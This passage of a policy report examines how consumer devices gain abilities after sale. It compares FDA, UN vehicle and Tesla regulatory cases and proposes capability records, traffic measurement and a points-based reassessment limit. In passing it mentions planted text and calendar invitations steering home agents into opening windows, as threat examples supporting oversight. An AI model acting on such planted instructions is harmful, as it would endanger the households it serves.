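Since January 2026, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) has allowed a non-invasive product to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as wellness information under certain conditions. The maker must not present the product as a way to diagnose or manage a disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device. If the numbers look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though its own testing can be enough. One example in the guidance is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure.

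WHOOP changed the boundaries on its dial so that people would not take them for clinical categories, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive. In June 2026 the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". The letter does not cover any other modification. WHOOP therefore has a clear baseline for this feature, which most makers of household products lack, but nobody has to examine the next change unless WHOOP raises it or the FDA notices it.

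The guidance now lets a wearable get quite close to medical use. Suppose a watch uses a light sensor to measure pulse during exercise, and an update uses the same sensor to estimate blood pressure. The next update shows the person's normal range and the trend over several months, and another suggests that seeing a health professional may help when a value is outside that range. A worried wearer may conclude from this that they have a medical problem, but the guidance permits all of these updates as long as the watch does not name a disease, call the value abnormal, apply a clinical threshold or keep sending alerts to manage a condition.

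Apple, by contrast, sought FDA clearance for its hypertension notification feature, received it in September 2025, and then added the feature through an update to watches that people already owned. The feature tells wearers about signs of possible high blood pressure but does not show a reading. A watch that names the disease needs a review, while a band that displays an estimate of blood pressure may not, even though both infer something about blood pressure from blood flow at the wrist. The difference lies mostly in what the product tells the wearer and what the maker claims.

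A test based on intended purpose gives companies a clear way to offer useful information without years of paperwork, and many people probably benefit from seeing that their blood pressure has risen. The weakness of any such test is that the accuracy of the estimate matters just as much to a person with undiagnosed hypertension whether the company calls it wellness or medicine. The FDA itself notes that its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

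Evidence of what a company claimed can also disappear. Karow reported that WHOOP revised its web pages after the new guidance and that the original marketing language could no longer be found there. The same problem arose with Google's alarm.

### Software identifiers for cars

Regulators in Europe, Japan and many other countries must approve a type of car before its maker may sell it. Until recently, they assumed that the car would stay much the same. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, adapts the approval system to over-the-air updates. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

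The regulation first requires the carmaker to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An authority or a technical service working for it audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must work out which cars it suits, whether it is compatible with their other software, and whether it affects anything covered by the type approval. Even when no authority needs to approve the update, the carmaker must record whether it adds or changes functions compared with when the car was registered, which gives the records a fixed baseline.

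The car must protect updates against tampering and return to a working version or a safe state if an installation fails. Owners must be able to find out an update's purpose and how it changes the car's functions before installing it. No one was required to give this kind of explanation to owners of the Echo speakers or Samsung refrigerators described earlier.

The regulation also defines an identifier for approved software, called the RXSWIN. The X stands for a UN regulation number. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, so the identifier for that software is R157SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents. If a maker chooses not to store the identifier in the car, it must give the authority a list that links software versions to approvals.

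The identifier changes only when an update requires an extended or new approval. Suppose a carmaker sends one update that improves the map display and another that lets the car change lanes by itself. The map update does not affect the approved functions, so the identifier stays the same. The lane-change update affects the steering approval, so the maker has to notify the authority. If the change requires new tests or alters the details on the approval certificate, the authority has to extend the approval, or issue a new one if the change is large enough. The maker then gives the software a new identifier. An inspector can therefore check whether a car has the software that the authority approved, but cannot tell from the identifier alone how many smaller changes have been made since.

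Here too, the carmaker is the first to judge whether an update affects the approval. It could wrongly decide that an update does not, but an outsider has audited the procedures it follows, and the authority can inspect its records.

### Tesla on both sides of the Atlantic

American carmakers certify their own cars, so no authority approves an update before release. From late 2014 Tesla built cars with a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors. In October 2015 an over-the-air update added Autosteer, which let those cars steer themselves within a lane while the driver supervised. Google's alarm also gained a new ability from hardware already inside it, a hidden microphone, but Tesla had told buyers about its sensors. No federal standard dealt specifically with a system like Autosteer, so Tesla had little to certify.

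The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, can investigate a car after it goes on sale and seek a recall. It began investigating Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer, in August 2021, after Teslas had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, eight years after the original update, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the system might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. These were nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall.

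The remedy was another over-the-air update, which added warnings and checks on the driver's attention and was far quicker than calling two million cars into a workshop. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked, citing later crashes. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. By then the agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a role.

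A smaller recall followed the same order of events. Tesla had released software that let some cars roll slowly through stop signs if the junction seemed clear. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, it recalled almost 54,000 cars and disabled the function with an update. A regulator that had to approve the software in advance would presumably have questioned a function that broke traffic law.

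In Europe, Tesla has had to seek regulators' approval before releasing its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes through city streets while the driver watches. Some American customers received the first version in October 2020, when European rules allowed much less. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, created a route for approving systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, but it did not cover everything Tesla's software could do. For the rest, Tesla sought an exemption for new technology from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

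In November 2025, five years after the American release, Tesla still had to demonstrate to the RDW that the software met the requirements. The RDW had scheduled that demonstration for February 2026 but said it remained to be seen whether the timetable would hold. Tesla had encouraged people to thank the RDW, which asked them to stop because their messages took up staff time and would not affect the decision.

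An exemption from one member state is also provisional. It applies only in that state, and in any others that choose to accept it, until the European Commission decides for the whole Union after a vote by the member states. Different authorities can therefore examine the same software in turn, which adds protection if they look at different risks but mostly adds delay if they repeat the same tests.

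Europe's system requires the company to produce evidence before release, whereas NHTSA had to collect evidence from crashes. The comparison does not show which approach has saved more lives. Tesla's published crash figures favour its software, but they do not fully account for differences in roads, cars and drivers. Europe's delay may have led to crashes that supervised driving would have prevented, or the lack of a delay in the United States may have harmed drivers and the people around them by encouraging drivers to stop paying attention.

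### What reviews cost

Good updates can be urgent. In 2018 Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, farther than a large pickup truck needed. Tesla sent an update within days, and in a new test the car stopped 19 feet sooner. If a review had delayed the update by months, owners would have driven with worse brakes in the meantime.

Security fixes are even more urgent, since a botnet like Mirai can spread within hours. The FDA and the UN regulation both let makers release most of these fixes without a new review. Under the FDA's software guidance, when only one of several changes needs a new clearance, the maker can release the others immediately if they work independently of it. The FDA expects makers to check that a security change has not affected anything else. This check takes some time, but skipping it would be reckless for an infusion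 pump.

The delays mainly affect new functions and can be long. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) submissions within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker's answers. The standard fee in the 2025 financial year was $24,335, with a lower rate for small businesses, and preparing the evidence usually costs much more. The standard fee equals the price of more than 440 of the $55 television boxes in Anthropic's experiment. A maker might respond by dropping useful features, or by releasing a new model and no longer updating the old one.

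Review does not guarantee safety either. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* examined devices that had gone through the stricter premarket approval and the changes the FDA later approved. An average of one more approved change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. Complicated devices may need both more changes and more recalls, but the association suggests that approving changes one at a time leaves some problems undiscovered.

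### What could work for household products

These systems use different baselines, which matters more for capability creep than how strict they are.

| System | What the maker compares an update with | Who examines it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a cleared medical device (US) | The last cleared version | The maker, then the FDA if the change is significant |
| Medical device with a change plan (US) | The plan the FDA authorised | The maker, using tests the FDA has already accepted |
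| Car under UN Regulation 156 | The approved type and, for new functions, the car as registered | The maker, then an authority if the approval is affected |
| Car in the United States | No required baseline | The maker |
| Typical speaker or television | Depends on the maker and the law | The maker |

The rule on cumulative changes would be the easiest to copy. Television makers already have to keep technical documentation in Europe, so comparing each new version with the last one they fully assessed would add little work. Under this rule, the maker of the speaker at the start of this report would have had to compare the 2026 version with the 2021 music player, and would almost certainly have found substantial changes. People outside the company might never see the comparison, but an authority could ask for it later and find out whether the company had made one.

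Household products would need a different threshold. The FDA asks about serious injury and medical performance, and a doorbell that starts to recognise faces would pass those questions easily. For household products, the maker could go through the capability profile and ask whether the product can now identify people, listen in new situations, control a lock or take instructions from someone else's text. These are factual questions, so they would be easier to answer consistently than whether risk has risen by 10%.

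Separating security fixes from new functions would also work well for consumer products. Owners could then install a fix without accepting a voice assistant, and a maker could delay a doubtful feature without leaving a vulnerability unpatched. The maker would have to test and support more combinations of software, so a company with a few engineers might reasonably separate the two only for major features.

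A software identifier costs little to add, and it would let a buyer or researcher check whether a speaker still has the software its maker assessed. In many countries, cars have regular inspections at which somebody can read the identifier. Nobody inspects speakers, so an identifier would be of little use unless people could look it up, for example in a public register. An identifier stored in the speaker would also stay the same if Amazon replaced the language model behind Alexa+, which runs on a server, unless the rules required the identifier to cover the service as well.

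Advance plans might be useful in a simpler form, without the FDA's kind of approval. If Google had listed a voice assistant among the possible future functions of its alarm, buyers would have had a reason to ask how it would hear them. The maker would need to publish the plan and keep it specific, because a plan that listed only "new smart features" would cover anything.

Requiring an authority to approve each new function would be much harder to justify. There are too many products, most new functions are harmless, and the makers of off-brand boxes would probably ignore the requirement. Requiring approval makes more sense for the few functions whose effects can be seriously harmful and difficult to undo. Apple's hypertension feature is a useful precedent because the company put an update for a popular consumer product through pre-market review and still released it to millions of people.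 A language-model agent that can unlock front doors might warrant a similar review, but one that can only dim the lights would not.

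## How total capability could be tracked

Nobody can compare a speaker with what it was when first sold unless somebody kept a description of it from that time. Makers' websites are unreliable for this because companies revise their product pages, as Google and WHOOP did. A useful record would keep old entries when new ones are added.

### What the record would contain

The record would start with the product's capability profile on the day it went on sale, including hardware that no feature used yet. Each later entry would give the date of a change, what it added, where the new ability runs, whether it is on by default, who can switch it on, and what assessment, if any, was made of it.

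Suppose the speaker sold as a music player in 2021 receives its four updates and then a fifth, in 2028, which lets it recognise visitors through the camera of a linked doorbell. Its record might look like this:

| Date | What the speaker gained | Where it runs | Default | Who can switch it on | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (first sale) | Music, tuning the sound to the room, a link to a phone | Speaker | On | Owner | Maker's self-declaration |
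| 2022 | Voice commands | Speaker and maker's servers | On | Owner or maker | Maker's security check |
| 2023 | Recognition of breaking glass and smoke alarms | Speaker | Off | Owner or maker | None |
| 2024 | Control of the lights and the front-door lock | Maker's servers | Off | Owner, by linking accounts | Maker's security check |
| 2026 | Language-model agent that can place orders | Supplier's model | On | Maker | Supplier's tests of the model |
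| 2028 | Recognition of visitors' faces | Maker's servers | Off | Owner or maker | Maker's reassessment of this feature |

Nobody in this example assessed the speaker as a whole. The 2028 reassessment might even leave out the lock, because a product sold before December 2027 has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements only for the part that changed.

By default, the speaker has voice commands and an agent but can't control the lock. The maker could later turn on recognition of breaking glass for everyone without changing the software, so a change of default needs to be recorded. So does the loss of a choice, as when Amazon stopped letting owners of some Echo speakers have voice commands processed on the device.

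The record should describe each product model without identifying the households that own it. A list of homes whose speakers control the front door would help burglars choose targets, and regulators would gain less from it.

### Why a count of features misleads

The speaker started with three abilities and ended with eight. But abilities also work together, and the number of possible pairs among n abilities is

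n(n − 1) / 2

Three abilities make three pairs, and eight make 28, because each new ability can combine with every older one. The fifth update added the eighth ability, and with it seven new pairs.

Counting pairs of features is not much better than counting single features, because most pairs hardly matter. A speaker that plays music and recognises smoke alarms is no more worrying than two devices that do one each. Face recognition combined with a door lock is more worrying, because a system that mistakes a stranger for a saved face can let the stranger in, whereas one that only sends alerts would just send the owner a puzzling message.

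A reviewer could start from the most serious action, unlocking the door, and work backwards. Seven of the 28 pairs include the lock. In four of those, the other ability responds to something a stranger can supply: a shouted command, a sound, a planted text or a face. For example, an owner might sensibly set the door to unlock when a smoke alarm goes off, and a burglar could then open it by playing a recording of an alarm through the letterbox.

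People find it hard to predict how features interact, even in a single device. *A Room With an Overview* (Norval and Singh, 2024) describes an experiment by Yarosh and Zave with a hypothetical smart lock that had four automatic features. Twenty participants had to say whether the door would be locked in each of 20 situations. They said they understood the lock, but their expectations did not match how it worked.

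### What network traffic reveals

Outside researchers can check part of a capability record by capturing a device's network traffic before and after an update. The studies of televisions used a similar method, capturing traffic before and after opting out.

In *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2025) studied traffic from 77 devices across 38 brands. They followed scripts to set up each device, use it, leave it idle and remove it from its app, because traffic differs between these phases. Ten devices, mostly cameras and hubs, had updates available during the experiment, so the researchers recorded their traffic before and after the updates.

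None of the ten devices contacted servers outside China before or after its update, and the number of third-party services they contacted did not change significantly. The encrypted share of traffic rose on most of the devices, for example from about 66% to 73% on a TP-Link camera.

These results are good for owners, but they do not rule out new abilities in the devices. If a camera already sends video to its maker, the maker can start recognising faces in it without the camera sending data anywhere new. The comparison also uses only 13 hours of traffic after the updates, across all ten devices. Better encryption protects owners, but it also limits what researchers can examine.

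Some software updates change a device's network traffic more clearly than others. *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks* (2025) compared traffic from different software versions on household devices. After an update, a TP-Link smart plug sent noticeably more of one type of traffic. A LIFX light bulb's traffic changed so little that the researchers needed a more sensitive statistical measure to detect the change. One difference was that the bulb had stopped sending test messages to the router. An owner could not tell from either device's traffic what the plug or the bulb could now do.

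A device's traffic can also change and then change back. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) describes software trained to identify devices from their traffic, then run for two years from January 2022 without retraining. It continued to recognise a Philips Hue Bridge but got worse at recognising at least ten other devices. Its overall performance partly recovered in the second half of 2023, which suggests that some devices had returned to earlier traffic patterns. Comparing only the first and last months could therefore miss a temporary change.

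### Measurements from volunteers' homes

A laboratory cannot test every product or go back to measure a device as it was before an unexpected update. Volunteers can help with both problems. In *IoT Inspector*, Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues (2019) released a free program that people run on a home computer. The user chooses which devices to monitor, and the program redirects traffic between those devices and the router through the computer. It uploads details such as the server addresses and the number of bytes in each five-second period, but not the contents of what the devices send.

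By the time the researchers published their results, 4,322 people had installed the program and it had collected traffic from 44,956 devices. In an early sample, televisions from 14 of 19 brands contacted advertising or tracking services. A collection this large could help track updates. If hundreds of doorbells of the same model began contacting a new server on the same day, the most likely explanation would be a change by the maker.

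The main weakness is that most people run the program only briefly. In the first month, only a quarter of users collected at least 2.8 hours of traffic. If a feature sends data once a day at a random time, the chance of seeing it in 2.8 hours is about 12%. Users had also labelled only 28% of the devices, so researchers had to infer what many of the others were.

A collection like this also needs constant updating. *What's on My Network?* (2025) uses IoT Inspector data from 2019 to 2022, which is useful as an early baseline but predates most household language-model agents.

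### Connections that the maker declares

A maker could also declare which connections its device needs. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019, RFC 8520) sets out a standard way to do this. When the device joins a network, it supplies a web address. A controller on the network downloads a signed file from that address, checks the signature and turns the file into rules.

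A light bulb's file might allow the bulb to contact only its maker's server. If malware like Mirai took over the bulb and tried to attack a website, the controller would block the traffic because the website was not in the file.

The series of files would be the most useful output for tracking. If somebody archived every version, each newly permitted connection would appear as a dated change. But a file has to change only when the device's network behaviour does. *FIDEM* (2026) explains that several versions of a device's software can share one file if they behave the same way on the network, and that even a camera and a doorbell from the same maker may be able to share one. A doorbell could therefore gain face recognition without any change to its file.

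Few makers have adopted the standard, partly because accurate files are hard to produce. According to *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026), knowledge of what a device connects to may be spread across several teams in a large company. Hamza, Ranathunga and Habibi Gharakheili built a tool that instead generates a file from recorded traffic and can help network operators notice later changes (*Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles*, 2019).

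Lotto and colleagues point out that traffic-based methods can need four to six months of recordings. Even then, the methods may miss a connection that the device makes only after a fault. If an intruder already controls the device, the file may also permit the intruder's traffic.

Lotto and colleagues' own tool, AutoMUD, analyzes the device's source code with the help of a language model. It can therefore find connections the device could make but never has, and it links each rule to the code behind it. They tested it on common programs for transferring files and logging in remotely, not on a complete household product.

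Outsiders rarely have a product's source code, so AutoMUD is mainly useful to makers. A maker could run it on every release, compare the results, and attach a list of new connections to the capability record.

### Lists of software components

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to produce one in a machine-readable format, according to its annexes on cyberresilienceact.eu. The list is mainly meant for finding known security flaws, but comparing the lists for two releases could also show that a speaker had gained a face-recognition library.

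The list may also miss a new ability. The same machine-learning library can run a model that detects breaking glass or one that recognises voices. If the maker replaces one model with the other, the list might stay the same.

Outsiders often won't see the list anyway. The European Union lets makers decide whether to publish it, though an authority can request it if it needs the list to check that a product complies. SCHUTZWERK recommends keeping a file for each release that contains the component changes, an updated account of the threats, the test results and the approval decision. A maker that did this would already have much of the material for a capability record.

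The technical documentation required by the Act would be an even better starting point. It must state the intended purpose, describe how the software components fit together and, for hardware, include photographs or illustrations of the internal layout. An authority that asked for such a file might have learned about the microphone in Google's alarm. The maker must keep the documentation for at least ten years but must also keep it up to date, so it can serve as a baseline only if the maker saves the old versions too.

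### Labels, product passports and indexes of agents

A label is meant for buyers, unlike technical documentation. In 2020 Emami-Naeini and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a privacy and security label for connected devices. It lists what the sensors collect, why, and who receives the data, and it has a code that links to more detail online. A buyer would learn much more from this label than from a security mark.

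A printed label describes the product at the time of sale, and few people will look at the box again three years later. The maker can update the online part of the label, but overwriting the old text erases the original description.

The EU's digital product passport could be a better way to track a product's total capability. It is an electronic record that people open by scanning a code on the product, and it can show different information to owners, repairers and authorities. The EU created it mainly for information about materials, repair and recycling. The first passports are due in February 2027 for certain batteries, and in 2030 for toys. If the EU required it, a talking toy's passport could also list its language model and every later change.

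Labels and passports could record a change that happens only on a server, but they rely on the maker to report it. Public indexes of AI agents depend less on the maker of the household product. The AI Agent Index, which academic researchers launched in 2025, described 67 agents using public documents and developers' answers. It reported outside safety evaluations for fewer than 10% of them. A later edition covered 30 agents, mainly chatbots, browser agents and business tools, in more detail.

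An index can help someone find out which model an agent uses and what kinds of tools it can call, but not whether a family has connected the agent to its doorbell. An index published once a year will also miss many model changes.

### Detecting a change made only in the cloud

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Can it detect a change made only in the cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network measurement, in a laboratory or at home | Traffic | Destinations, timing and amounts of data | Only if the traffic changes |
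| Declared network behaviour | The maker's list of connections | Rules for the network | No, unless the device needs a new connection |
| Component list | The software's components | Their names and versions | Only if it covers the software on the server |
| Label or passport | The maker's statements | A public description | Yes, if the maker reports the change |
| Agent index | Public documents and developers' answers | A description of the agent | Yes, if the developer discloses the change and someone updates the entry |

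An outsider who does not want to rely on the maker can give the assistant the same tasks at regular intervals. Suppose it completes 60 of 100 tasks in March and 80 of 100 in April. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The improvement of 0.20 is about three times as large, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The same percentages would be weak evidence if there were only ten tasks.

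This method would have a reasonable chance of detecting a better language model behind an unchanged speaker. It would miss abilities that nobody thought to test or that never affect the answers. If a company started estimating customers' ages from their voices and kept the results to itself, the tests would probably not detect it.

### What makers have to report since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report any flaw in their products that an attacker is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The duty covers products already on the market, and according to SCHUTZWERK it continues after the maker has stopped supporting them.

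ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour report. Small companies must also report but do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, according to TechInformed.

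ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform for these reports. A national response team receives each one and normally forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Under EU law, these teams must also give market surveillance authorities the information they need, and makers must inform affected users.

These reporting requirements don't cover a new ability that works as the maker intended. A maker doesn't have to report an update that lets a speaker distinguish a child's voice from an adult's, though it probably would have to report a later break-in that stole the voice data. The researchers who opened windows with planted calendar invitations were testing their own accounts, so no attacker was exploiting the flaw. If a burglar used the same method, the maker would probably have to report it, but only after the windows had been opened.

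The Act's provision for voluntary reports is more promising. It lets anyone notify the authorities about near misses and threats that could affect a product's risk profile. A researcher could use it to report a speaker whose agent had gained control of a lock and could also read strangers' messages. The platform does not accept voluntary reports yet, but ENISA plans to add them in a later phase (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

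The platform also does not record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so authorities need the maker's own records to check whether it met the deadline.

ENISA must use the reports to write a study of cybersecurity trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. If capability records existed by then, ENISA could check whether products that gained many abilities after sale had more incidents than similar products that did not. This comparison would be better evidence about the security risks of capability creep than a collection of striking cases.

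### A limit on total change

Under current EU law, the maker decides whether each update is substantial. A different rule could require a new assessment once the total change since first sale passes a limit. This rule is hypothetical, not a published proposal. It combines the capability profile with the FDA's practice of comparing accumulated changes with the last cleared device.

Each part of the profile that gains something new scores one point. An action that is hard to undo, such as unlocking a door or spending money, scores two. Security fixes and new languages score nothing. The maker must reassess the whole product when the total exceeds five points, or when an update creates a pair of abilities on a short official list. In this example, the listed pairs are a door lock with an agent and a door lock with face recognition. After a full assessment, the count towards the limit resets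 to zero, but the public record still shows the total since first sale.

| Update | Points | Total since last full assessment | Total since first sale | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: voice commands | 3 (sensing, inference, connection) | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2023: breaking glass and alarms | 1 (inference) | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2024: lights and lock | 3 (connection, unlocking) | 7 | 7 | Yes, over the limit |
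| 2026: agent | 5 (inference, connection, purchases, control over updates) | 5 | 12 | Yes, agent with lock |
| 2028: visitors' faces | 2 (inference, connection) | 2 | 14 | Yes, face recognition with lock |

The 2024 update scores only three points, which would not exceed the limit by itself, but it leads to an assessment because the maker must also count the two earlier updates. The 2028 update scores even less and is flagged only because of the list of pairs.

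The points and the limit are arbitrary, so a regulator would need to try them on the histories of real products. Ring's doorbells would be a good test. Detecting people in the video, the Neighbors app and Familiar Faces might each score one point, and Search Party two. The total is five, so the doorbell would fall just short of reassessment despite having gone from motion alerts to face recognition. That seems wrong, and suggests that identifying people should score at least two points.

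A maker could do most of these assessments itself and publish the date and a short summary. An outside examiner would be worth the expense for the listed pairs. The maker would also need a contract requiring its supplier to announce changes to the language model, because the maker can only score changes it knows about.

### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

The record itself should take fairly little work to keep. A company with 40 models and monthly updates would make at most 480 entries a year. At half an hour each, that is 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. The actual total should be lower because most updates would not change the profile.

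Cloud software could make the work much harder, because companies may change it many times a day. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the Act should cover cloud software only if it is essential to the product's functions and was developed by the manufacturer or someone acting for it. The group feared that the obligations would otherwise become unmanageable. A capability record can avoid most of this burden by requiring an entry only when the profile changes. Companies would have to record that a server had started recognising faces, but not that it had become faster.

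The assessments would cost more than the record. Smaller companies already struggle with the risk assessments and component lists that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A regulator could reasonably ask them to reassess only when an update creates a listed pair. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because their speakers can unlock doors just as Amazon's can.

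Trade secrets are a weaker objection. The public needs to know that a doorbell recognises faces on the maker's servers, not how the model works or what data the maker used to train it. The maker could publish each entry on the day it releases the feature, so competitors would not see its plans. If some details are sensitive, such as a supplier's name, the maker could give them only to authorities, as the Act already allows for technical documentation.

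Makers gaming the rule would be a more serious problem. Splitting a large change into small updates would not help a maker much if the rule adds them up, but vague descriptions might. An entry such as "improved home awareness" could mean anything from better sound to face recognition. Standard yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product can identify people or control a lock, would leave less room for this. A maker might also fill the original profile with every ability it could imagine. To prevent that, the profile should include only abilities that the maker had released and assessed at first sale, with planned abilities listed separately.

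Researchers could check entries against network traffic and repeated tests, though neither would catch every false statement. Makers of off-brand boxes might file nothing. Shops and online marketplaces could refuse to sell products that have no record, which would be easier than finding a company that has disappeared.

### Too many notices

A record that sent every owner a message about every change would soon become useless. Norval and Singh note that too much information can make a system harder to understand. They asked 126 people what they would want to know in various smart-home situations, held two design workshops and tested the resulting ideas with another 56 people. They conclude that, in general, information should suit the person and the situation, and help them act.

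Owners also have trouble with tasks that look simple to engineers. In *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), participants trying to follow security advice for connected devices reached a confirmed update of the device's software in only 38 of 84 sessions. Median frustration, on a scale up to 100, was 10 when the update was for the device's own software and 90 when there was no update to find. A tracking system that requires owners to read technical entries and compare versions would probably fail in the same way.

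The full record should therefore be mainly for authorities, researchers, journalists and shops. The owner needs a message when a product starts to identify people, listen in new situations, spend money or control access to the home, and when the maker switches on such an ability by default. The owner of the hypothetical speaker would get about five messages in seven years, each with a way to refuse the new ability. These messages don't reach a courier whose face the doorbell scans, so the public record should also be easy to find for people who never bought the product.
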